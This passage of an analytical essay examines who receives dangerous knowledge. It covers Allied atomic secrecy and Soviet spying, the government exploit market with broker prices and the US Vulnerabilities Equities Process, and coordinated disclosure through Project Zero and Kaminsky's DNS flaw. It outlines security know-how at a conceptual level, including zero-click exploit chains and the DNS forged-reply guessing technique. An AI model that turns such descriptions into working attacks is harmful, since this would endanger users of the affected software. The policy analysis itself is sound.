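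The MAUD findings were the most valuable thing Britain had to offer, and sharing them used up much of its leverage. The United States now knew why a bomb should work, and it had the money and factories to build one. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in 1945, later said Britain had helped because it believed the Americans would freely share what they learned, and had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines. Truman's memoir extract *Control of Atomic Weapons* summarises Attlee's argument, and mentions Roosevelt's 1941 proposal to coordinate the two efforts but no written promise to share the results. By February 1943 cooperation had broken down, and the State Department's *List of papers* shows Winston Churchill asking Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins to resume it.

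The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that August. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully. But the countries would share information about large plants only under special arrangements that a joint committee had to approve, so Britain had no clear right to the knowledge it needed to make its own bombs. Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

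In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. Both promises were weak because they were secret. Congress didn't learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement. The Secretary of War had to ask the British for one, and the photograph they sent is enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

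In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Attlee thought this covered the design of plants. Truman replied in April 1946 that nobody had told him it did, and that he wouldn't have signed if they had. He also thought it would look bad to help Britain build a plant just after the three countries had called for the United Nations to control atomic energy. Arneson records in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman's officials also didn't want to help put plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

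Attlee sent a long appeal in June, and Truman waited to answer until Congress had acted. On 1 August Truman signed the McMahon Act, which severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain, which had supplied the idea. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947) reports that when the British foreign secretary complained the next year that Washington had not kept its promises, the American ambassador answered that the law bound his government.

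Britain still had uranium ore, which the United States needed. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new supplies equally, and Britain was piling up more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Ore gave Britain better leverage than the MAUD findings, which the Americans had needed only once, because they needed more ore every year. In late 1947 the United States reopened negotiations. Under the January 1948 settlement, it got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed.

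The same settlement ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Leading senators had been very disturbed to discover the veto, and removing it was one of the main American aims. Attlee tried to regain some say in December 1950, when he feared that Truman might use the bomb in the Korean War. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) describes Truman promising not to consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a man's word didn't make it any better. His advisers then had him replace the promise with wording they had drafted, and asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

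### Bohr and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought Britain and the United States had chosen too few recipients. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, whatever the Allies did. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviets that the project existed before using their own bomb, but to withhold the technical details until both sides had agreed on safeguards. He argued that an early approach might win enough trust for international control, while a surprise would start an arms race. His proposal was narrower than sharing the weapon with the Soviets, which is how Ord describes it.

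Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt in 1944 and that Churchill then flatly rejected the idea. If Roosevelt was convinced, he did not stay convinced. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the record of the Hyde Park meeting, rejects the suggestion of informing the world about the bomb with a view to international control. It also orders enquiries to ensure that Bohr was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians". Four days later, Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) noted that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviets, had arrived at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory the previous month.

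In hindsight, the Allies had little to lose by taking Bohr's advice, because the Soviets already knew what he wanted to tell them. The Allies might also have gained very little, since Stalin could have taken the news as a threat or asked for the blueprints. Ord doubts that anyone can say how much Bohr's plan would have helped, or whether it was a good idea given the information available in 1944. The plan would at least have tested Soviet intentions while revealing much less than the spies did.

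In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, submitted the Franck Report to the US government. The report said that America couldn't keep its lead for long through secrecy, since other countries knew the basic science and could work out the rest. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. A demonstration would have revealed that the weapon worked, but so did the attack on Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

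By then the scientists had very little influence. Years earlier, Bush had told them to help make the bomb and not to discuss policy. That June, a scientific panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan first had a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition never reached the president, and Groves dismissed many of its signers. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and about 140,000 within five months. In the last section's model, these deaths count toward M, the harm done by the recipient, which Szilard had been unable to limit since 1940.

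### Fuchs and Hall choose another recipient

Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined its bomb project in May 1941. In his 1950 confession, he said he had decided to inform the Soviet Union when he learned what the work was for. He had complete confidence in Soviet policy then, and believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. He also said he later came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but by then it had his documents, including a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

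Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, reasoned more like Bohr. He said in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war and pushed American politics in a dangerous direction. At first he meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but according to Ord, he gave them a detailed description of the bomb's design and how to purify plutonium. Unlike Bohr, who took his proposal to the two heads of government and accepted their refusal, Hall consulted nobody who might have pointed out the flaws in his plan.

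Fuchs and Hall both told themselves that they were helping an ally, and in 1944 the Soviet Union was one. The United States was sending it enormous quantities of goods and industrial information, and even some uranium, though deliberately of poor quality. Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money and found that appeals to the good of the world worked better, so screening only for greed would have missed both men.

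John Cairncross, a British civil servant, leaked a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in September 1941, two months after the committee finished it and perhaps slightly before American scientists saw it. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of fuel and graphite, which can't work without enriched uranium. Once they knew the Americans were using ordinary uranium, they quickly found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite.

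Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on when Moscow learned about plutonium. Spies reported it in March 1943. Without them, the Soviets would have read about it in August 1945, in the American government's official account of its own project. By these estimates, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, instead of 1949.

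I would treat even one year as uncertain. The Soviet programme was very short of uranium, and its director believed that ore captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. Designs couldn't save much time until there was enough uranium to fuel the reactor. It's also unclear how much of the saving came from Fuchs and Hall, since Ord only tentatively names Fuchs as the source of the 1943 reports and lists several other spies. For comparison, Britain, the ally that had supplied the original idea and then lost access, tested its first bomb in 1952.

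Hall's fear of an American monopoly is hard to assess. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and didn't use it again after Nagasaki. That is evidence against his fear, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the monopoly had lasted longer.

### What the scientists could have known about Germany

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, although Szilard, Frisch and Peierls had all feared that Hitler would get one first. Ord's account suggests that German scientists never considered a fast-neutron bomb. They first tried the most efficient reactor layout in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, and they still hadn't achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Germany had nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

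Nobody could have known this in 1939 or 1940. Fission was a German discovery, and Germany had set up a secret project within months, about a year before Britain made a similar commitment. The Einstein letter warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Then Germany invaded Norway and captured the world's main heavy water plant. The scientists also had good reason to expect others to have the same ideas soon, since three physicists had just thought of the chain reaction within a week.

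They were much worse at judging how long it would take to turn the idea into a weapon. The MAUD report put the cost of a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Anyone who believed the lower figure was right to worry, because Germany could easily have afforded it. Knowing the true cost would have made a German bomb during the war look much less likely, but it might also have led Britain and the United States not to try.

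I think the German threat was a good reason to tell the British government in 1940 and the American government in 1941. It was a weaker reason for the patent. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was less concerned about Germany in 1934 than in 1939, and the patent contained little worth hiding.

The argument also weakened as the war went on, and the governments were slow to check it. Ord finds it surprising that they spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. They made a serious effort only after the Normandy landings in June 1944, when American teams raced ahead of the troops to look for German laboratories. By the end of that year, captured papers had shown that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The Hyde Park record had already named Japan as the possible target in September. Joseph Rotblat had helped to start the British project because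 he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos when he heard that there wouldn't be one, but most of his colleagues stayed.

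## What happens when software flaws are sold to a government?

People who find software flaws have more options than the atomic physicists, who could choose among only a few governments and were rarely motivated by money. They can report a flaw to the software's maker, publish it, or sell it, and a government often pays the most.

### How a sale works

A researcher finds a flaw in software such as a phone's operating system and writes an exploit for it. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so the researcher usually has to link a few exploits into a "full chain" that takes over the whole device. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning they work without the victim opening or tapping anything.

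Most sellers need a broker, because few agencies advertise for exploits. Some brokers introduce sellers to buyers and take a commission, which *What Is a Bug Worth?* puts at 15 to 17 per cent, based on accounts from two former brokers. Others, such as Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, buy exploits themselves and resell them to their own clients. Some defence contractors also employ researchers and sell the exploits they make directly to governments. BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Exploit Trading Business* says the trade can be legal but its members tend to be very secretive about their customers. A researcher who sells through a broker may never learn which government got the exploit.

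Once the buyer has tested the exploit, the two sides agree on who else may have it. An exclusive sale earns the seller more, because each extra customer who uses the flaw makes it more likely that someone will notice it. But the seller still knows the flaw after the sale and could sell it again, and the buyer would have little chance of proving that it had.

Buyers can protect themselves by paying in stages. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player from a Russian researcher for $45,000 in three instalments, according to Vlad Tsyrklevich, who analysed the company's leaked emails. If later instalments depend on the flaw staying unfixed, a seller who resells it or tips off the software's maker loses money. Buyers also keep paying for repairs, because an ordinary software update can break an exploit. But these terms also give the seller a financial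 reason to want the flaw left unfixed.

### The seller's problem

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the market for information. Buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA), ran into this problem when he tried to sell two exploits. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) gives dates and prices for both attempts.

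Miller found the first flaw one evening in the summer of 2005, in a common Linux program that attackers could reach over a network. The NSA took until July 2006 to clear it for release, after a dispute over whether it was classified. A friend with government contacts then offered it to several agencies, in return for 10 per cent of the sale price. One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so fast that he thought he "could have gotten a lot more", as he recalled in an interview that Soghoian (2012) quotes in a talk on exploit sales.

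The agency would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, so Miller handed it over for testing on 11 August. Two weeks later the agency was still testing it and he had not been paid. He posted a hash of the exploit, a short string computed from the file, to a public mailing list. Making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so he could later prove that he had held the exploit on that date. This gave him evidence that he had written it, but he could not use the hash to make anyone pay. On 28 August he accepted $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and the agency paid on 8 September.

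An acquaintance of Miller's found the second flaw, in Microsoft PowerPoint, on 20 January 2007. Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 for it and a company $20,000, but he received offers as low as $5,000. He agreed to sell it to a foreign security company for $12,000 and was ready to send the exploit before being paid. He then learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after the discovery.

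Even a vague description can reveal a flaw. Miller imagines a seller who says only that a file-transfer program has a flaw that can be exploited reliably without a password. Very little of the program's code runs before it asks for the password, so a competent buyer could search that part and find the flaw for free. Naming the first affected version has the same effect, because the buyer can look at what changed in it.

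Miller suggested that the seller demonstrate the exploit in person. The buyer brings the software on discs and installs it on the seller's computer while the seller watches. The seller attacks that computer over a cable and then takes it home, so the buyer sees that the exploit works but can't record how. This is slow and expensive, and a seller with very advanced hardware could cheat. The seller can also threaten to publish the flaw if the buyer steals it, since publication would make it worthless to both.

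The sale that succeeded did so largely because Miller had worked at the NSA. His contacts knew whom to call, and the agency could believe that he wouldn't resell the exploit. A stranger with an equally good exploit would have had neither advantage. Brokers provide the contacts and credibility that such sellers lack, but both sides then have to trust the broker, which accumulates flaws from many researchers.

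### What brokers offer

When Miller was selling, nobody published prices, and the estimates he collected for an Internet Explorer flaw ranged from $5,000 to $250,000. Some brokers now publish price lists. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares Crowdfense's list, as of April 2026, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers pass every flaw to the software's maker.

| Target | Crowdfense's advertised price | Pwn2Own prize |
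|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click full chain | $5–7 million | $150,000–250,000 for a phone full chain |
| Android, zero-click full chain | $5 million | As above |
| Windows, zero-click full chain | $1 million | No direct equivalent |
| Escape from VMware's virtual machines | $500,000 | $150,000–250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Not in the contest |
| Home or small-office router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |

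The programme's highest offer was $9 million for a zero-click exploit chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Apple pays $2 million for a comparable chain, and bonuses can more than double that, Schneier reports in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*.

Operation Zero, a Russian broker founded in 2021, raised its top offer for iPhone and Android exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023. SecurityWeek reported that the broker specified "the end user is a non-NATO country". By early 2025 the offer had fallen to $2.5 million. That March, SecurityWeek found, the firm advertised up to $4 million for an exploit chain that started with the messaging service Telegram, and up to $500,000 for a simpler attack that needed one click from the victim.

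Advertised prices are maximums, set partly for publicity. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) estimates that brokers have paid 30 to 70 per cent of the advertised price. Price also does not track the harm an exploit can do. TrendAI points out that state hackers have used a single firewall exploit against hundreds of victims, although such exploits cost a small fraction of the price of a chain of exploits that compromises a phone. Phone chains are expensive largely because they are hard to build.

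### How the United States decides what to keep

Governments both use flaws and depend on software that contains them. The United States weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, set up in 2010, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The journalist Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, sets out how the original charter works:

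1. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends keeping it or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board. They include the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, but also the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes.
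4. If the board decides to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using it.

The board can also tell only selected organisations about a flaw, or limit how agencies use it. The revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

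The latest official count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, covers the 2023 fiscal year. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 of them new to the process and 10 that it had earlier decided to keep. The office doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers then patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The office also published no figure for how many flaws the government kept.

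Officials have said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that rate held for the 29 new ones, the board kept about three new flaws at most that year. Yet it also released 10 old ones, and at that pace it would have needed more than three years to keep that many. Either the government was clearing out an older stockpile, or it has kept more flaws in some years than the percentage suggests. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

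The process also exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, though the agency has to report the exemption to the board's chair. Zetter explains that a seller would want such an agreement when the sale isn't exclusive. The exemption therefore covers flaws that the seller may also be selling to others. A buyer that wanted to protect its own public would review these flaws first, because they are the most likely to be in somebody else's hands.

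The government also hasn't always followed its own rules. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it reviewed its own. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) criticised the later process for weak accountability and transparency. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public can't tell how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the ones that defend against them. Most of the process is policy and not law, so any administration can change the balance.

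### China's reporting rule

The Chinese government learns of many flaws without buying them. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, and restricts publication before a fix exists. It encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the state, but the 48-hour deadline applies only to the companies.

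This removes Arrow's problem, since the state names no price and the company can't choose the recipient. It also seems to have hidden a trade that used to be open. TrendAI found an archived price list from a Chinese buying programme called Nvwa, and says recent regulation has made most such programmes invisible to the public.

A patch rarely takes less than 48 hours, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw while it can still be exploited. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how flaws reported to the ministry also reach a body run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft has suggested that the rule helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. That is plausible, but their use of zero-days could have grown anyway, and outsiders can't see which flaws came through the reporting system.

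The two systems put the public at risk in different ways. Under the Chinese rule, the maker already knows about the flaw and can fix it, so the state may have only weeks to use it, but the state sees every flaw that companies report. The American process covers far fewer flaws, but makers may not learn for years about the ones the government keeps secret.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

A government that keeps a flaw secret takes the risk that someone else will find it. Two studies from 2017 estimated that risk and reached different answers.

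RAND obtained 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that makes and sells them. It then checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public in less than a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile.

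In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used software makers' records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android phone system. They counted how often two or more people had reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are discovered at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9 per cent within 60 days.

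A flaw has about an 11 per cent chance of being rediscovered within two years at RAND's rate, and a 28 to 36 per cent chance at the rates from *Taking Stock*. RAND's rate is almost exactly the one used in the earlier model for the case in which attackers are far off (r = 0.005 a month).

Much of the disagreement comes from the data each study used. People who report flaws to makers often look in the same places with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws, and flaws that are easy to find dominate the records. Exploit developers keep the flaws that look hard to find and discard many others. RAND's figure is probably nearer the truth for a government stockpile, but it is also likely to be too low, because it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, as a rival intelligence agency would. *Taking Stock* also has a bias that lowers its figure, because makers fix a flaw soon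 after the first report, which leaves less time for anyone to find it again.

Both datasets predate AI models that can find flaws, and those models have been improving quickly since 2025. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a flaw that is still secret but sits in software that people now routinely search with AI. A half-day still has some value to attackers, but its owner can't assume that no one else has found it. IT Brief UK likewise expects secret flaws to have shorter useful lives as more people scan the same code with automated tools. Two governments that use similar models may also find similar flaws. If so, developers like those in RAND's sample would find the same flaws as others more often, as the bug hunters in *Taking Stock* did.

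AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* disagrees about the most valuable flaws, arguing that if AI had made them common, the new supply would have pushed prices down, whereas brokers' top offers have risen for a decade. AISLE sells security software and has an interest in the question, but the distinction between easy and hard flaws is reasonable. The price evidence is weaker. Offers began rising long before AI could find serious flaws, and phones have become harder to attack. Buyers whose exploits stop working sooner also have to replace them more often, which raises demand.

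RAND's average of 6.9 years is therefore a poor guide for a government deciding today whether to keep a flaw, especially one in popular open-source code. A yearly review made some sense when flaws stayed secret that long. If many now stay secret for only months, others could find and use a flaw well before the board reviews it again. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) calls for changes to the equities process because of the AI-driven surge in flaws.

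AI also makes Arrow's problem worse for sellers. In Miller's example, a buyer with a hint still needed the skill and patience to search the code, but a good AI model may now be able to do that search for the buyer.

### What the recipients did with them

The best-known loss from a government's store of exploits is EternalBlue, which attacked the file-sharing system in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, while some officials worried about what would happen if it leaked. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in March 2017, apparently after the NSA warned the company, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

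On 12 May somebody combined EternalBlue with ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The resulting attack, WannaCry, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, combined EternalBlue with a second leaked NSA exploit. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, it began in Ukraine and spread to hospitals, power companies, shipping companies and banks elsewhere. A White House official put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the United States blamed the Russian military.

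The NSA probably developed EternalBlue itself, so this was not strictly a failed purchase, but bought exploits are stored in a similar way and can leak in the same way. The patch came two months before WannaCry, which hit those who hadn't installed it. An earlier warning would have given them years to do so. If the *Post* is right about the dates, the NSA was already using EternalBlue during the period when, by Daniel's account, it alone reviewed which flaws it kept.

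Theft, as in this episode, may also be a larger risk than rediscovery. At RAND's rate, a given flaw has a one in 17 chance each year of becoming public through rediscovery. If a government's whole store leaked once every 17 years, each flaw would become public about as often, but all of them would do so on the same day. Debates about keeping flaws have tended to concentrate on rediscovery, which researchers can measure.

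Even without a leak, a government may misuse the software it buys. Hacking Team sold governments a program that secretly read a target's messages and listened through the microphone, and it bought exploits to get the program onto phones and computers. In 2014 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs that somebody had used the program against Ethiopian journalists abroad. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's emails and files, which showed that its customers included the FBI, but also the security services of Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The leak also included the company's exploits, and criminals were using a Flash exploit from it within days.

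The researchers who supplied Hacking Team had little say in any of this. Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU called companies in this trade "modern-day merchants of death" (quoted in Fortune, 2015), partly because it is hard to trace where a sold exploit ends up. A giver who cares how a capability is used needs to specify the recipient more narrowly than "a government".

Lawfare reports that Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before becoming general manager of Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sold only to the US government and select allies. Over three years from 2022, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts with a payment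 for each sale and further payments for support, much like the terms of a legitimate deal.

The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, about what he reportedly made. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The same day the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, which had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the number it actually reached is not public.

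Even $4 million works out to $500,000 per component, and $1.3 million to about $160,000, while Operation Zero was publicly offering $20 million for a full chain. The comparison is loose because a component is only part of a chain, but it fits the view that the headline offers are mostly advertising. Those offers were still enough to tempt a well-paid executive with a career in intelligence.

### Is it better that governments buy?

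The most concrete argument for selling flaws to a government is that police can use them in lawful investigations. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in *Lawful Hacking* (2014) that police should use existing flaws instead of making companies build in wiretap access, because built-in access would weaken everyone's security. The FBI did something like this in 2016. After Apple refused to write software to help it open the iPhone of a dead gunman from the San Bernardino attack, the FBI paid an outside firm to do it. The *Washington Post* later identified the firm as Azimuth Security, which has since become part of Trenchant.

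That was a narrow use, on one phone that the FBI had legal authority to search. Bellovin and colleagues also wanted police to tell the makers about the flaws they use, so that an investigation would not leave everyone else exposed. When a government limits its use in this way and reports the flaws, the case for buying them is good. Hacking Team's customer list shows that many buyers do neither, and the American exemption for non-disclosure agreements lets even a careful government easily avoid reporting.

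The intelligence argument is harder to test because successful operations stay secret while disasters like WannaCry become public, so the public record is bound to look worse than the truth. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait have argued that reviewing flaws for disclosure inherently harms American intelligence. According to a reply in Just Security, the review exists to consider other interests too, since the use of these tools can affect the security of everyone in the country. A narrower and stronger objection, made in Lawfare, is that the government loses a source of intelligence when it discloses a flaw, and the public gains nothing if nobody deploys a patch. The agencies could answer this objection by checking what happened to the 39 flaws, but they don't collect that information.

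The last argument is that a researcher who can't sell to a government will sell to criminals. Miller's account gives this little support. He never seriously considered selling to criminals, which would have exposed him to prosecution, and the other bidder for the PowerPoint flaw was a security company. For researchers like him, governments compete mainly with the software makers and contests that pay for flaws, and draw people away from them. Apple's $2 million reward is one attempt to compete with government buyers.

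Rival governments are more realistic alternative buyers than criminals, and Operation Zero's advertisements show that at least one is bidding. But buying a flaw doesn't take it off the market, because the seller can sell it again. High Western demand also didn't keep Trenchant's components from a Russian broker. The company unit that made them did so because allied governments would pay for them, and the man running that unit sold them to the broker.

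## What happens when a flaw is told only to those who can fix it?

A government that buys a software flaw usually wants it left unfixed, while the software's maker usually wants to fix it and can remove the danger for everyone. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, commonly 90 days, the finder publishes anyway.

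Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, shows why the deadline matters. Google's researchers had earlier let makers decide, for over a decade, when the public would hear about a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months, and makers never fixed some flaws at all (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025 the team had put a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One maker responded 40 per cent faster, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Part of this gain may have come from delaying work on other finders' reports, since some makers put Project Zero's reports ahead of those with no deadline.

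Until November 2026, Google Project Zero also gave users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. Under this *90+30 policy*, a maker had 90 days to patch the flaw, and if it did so on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. A maker that needed slightly longer than 90 days could ask for 14 more. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had only seven days. If a maker refused to fix a flaw, the team published the report.

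Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers very little, because a typical report covers one link in an exploit chain, and anyone able to build the rest could find flaws of their own. This argument depends on the rest being hard to build, which is less true now that AI models can do much of that work.

The team normally tells only the maker and turns down requests from other affected organisations. It found that sharing reports under embargo, a promise of silence until an agreed date, led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. But some flaws affect so many products that one maker can't fix them alone.

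### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names like google.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. When one DNS server requests an address from another, the reply has to carry the right identification number, one of about 65,000. An attacker could forge a reply and guess the number. But servers store each answer and don't request it again until it expires, so attackers rarely got a chance to guess.

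Kaminsky asked the server for names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these, so each name gave him another guess, and one correct guess was enough to redirect traffic meant for Google. His test attacks took as little as 10 seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so nearly every maker's DNS software had it. Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software and who knew the other makers. On 31 March they gathered 16 experts and representatives of software makers at Microsoft's offices near Seattle. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* reports that many flew in without knowing why. Kaminsky listed the people he had needed in a post republished as CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration*,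 including engineers from Microsoft and Cisco, several independent DNS specialists, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to flaws.

CERT then contacted about 150 makers. It first sent a survey with no details about the flaw, to find out who had written their own DNS software, and only then sent the technical description and the timetable (Faber, 2008, *Responsible Disclosure*).

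The makers agreed to release their patches together on 8 July, since an attacker could have studied the first patch and attacked everyone still waiting for theirs. They also chose a fix that didn't reveal Kaminsky's trick, because another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, had recommended it years earlier as a general precaution. A forged reply now had to match a second random number, which raised the odds against a guess to more than a billion to one. Kaminsky had meanwhile arranged to reveal everything at a conference on 6 August, which kept the makers to their date. According to Santa Clara Magazine, Vixie said it had helped to start the countdown before they showed anyone the flaw.

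The details of the flaw stayed secret for the 14 weeks between the meeting and the patches, but for only 13 days after that. On 8 July Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed and was serious, withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days. Several of them suspected a publicity stunt. The next day he briefed a few of the critics in confidence, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, who then urged everyone to patch.

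On 21 July Halvar Flake, a researcher who hadn't been at the briefing, published a close but incomplete guess at the flaw. Matasano then published the rest on its blog. The company quickly took the post down, but subscribers' software had already saved copies, as *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008) noted that day. Ptacek said he had meant the post to appear only after the conference.

The leak came from a recipient who had no DNS software to fix and whom Kaminsky had told only to win his support. A week before the leak, Kaminsky had told Vamosi (2008), in *The man who changed Internet security*, that he should have told more people in advance, since those he left out had ridiculed the announcement. The flaw probably wouldn't have stayed secret much longer without the leak. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher worked it out 51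 hours after the announcement. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw in the 25 years before the announcement, but afterward researchers knew that there was something to find.

Just after the details leaked, 52 per cent of the systems that visitors tested on Kaminsky's website were still vulnerable, down from 86 per cent in the first week, according to Information Security News. People who test their own systems are probably quicker than average to patch. Faber, whose measurements didn't depend on volunteers, found that the vulnerable share of one group of servers fell from 62 per cent at the start to 25 per cent after a month. Kaminsky (2009), in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, put the share of servers patched after a month at about two-thirds. He had expected half to be patched after a year.

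A public attack tool appeared two days after the leak, and CERT had confirmation of attacks by 30 July. One of the first attacks sent some AT&T customers to a fake Google page full of advertisements. Faber concluded that the long private period added very little risk, while the early publication led to attacks before people finished patching. The conclusion about the private period is plausible for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for decades, but it wouldn't hold for one that attackers were close to finding.

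### Spectre and Meltdown

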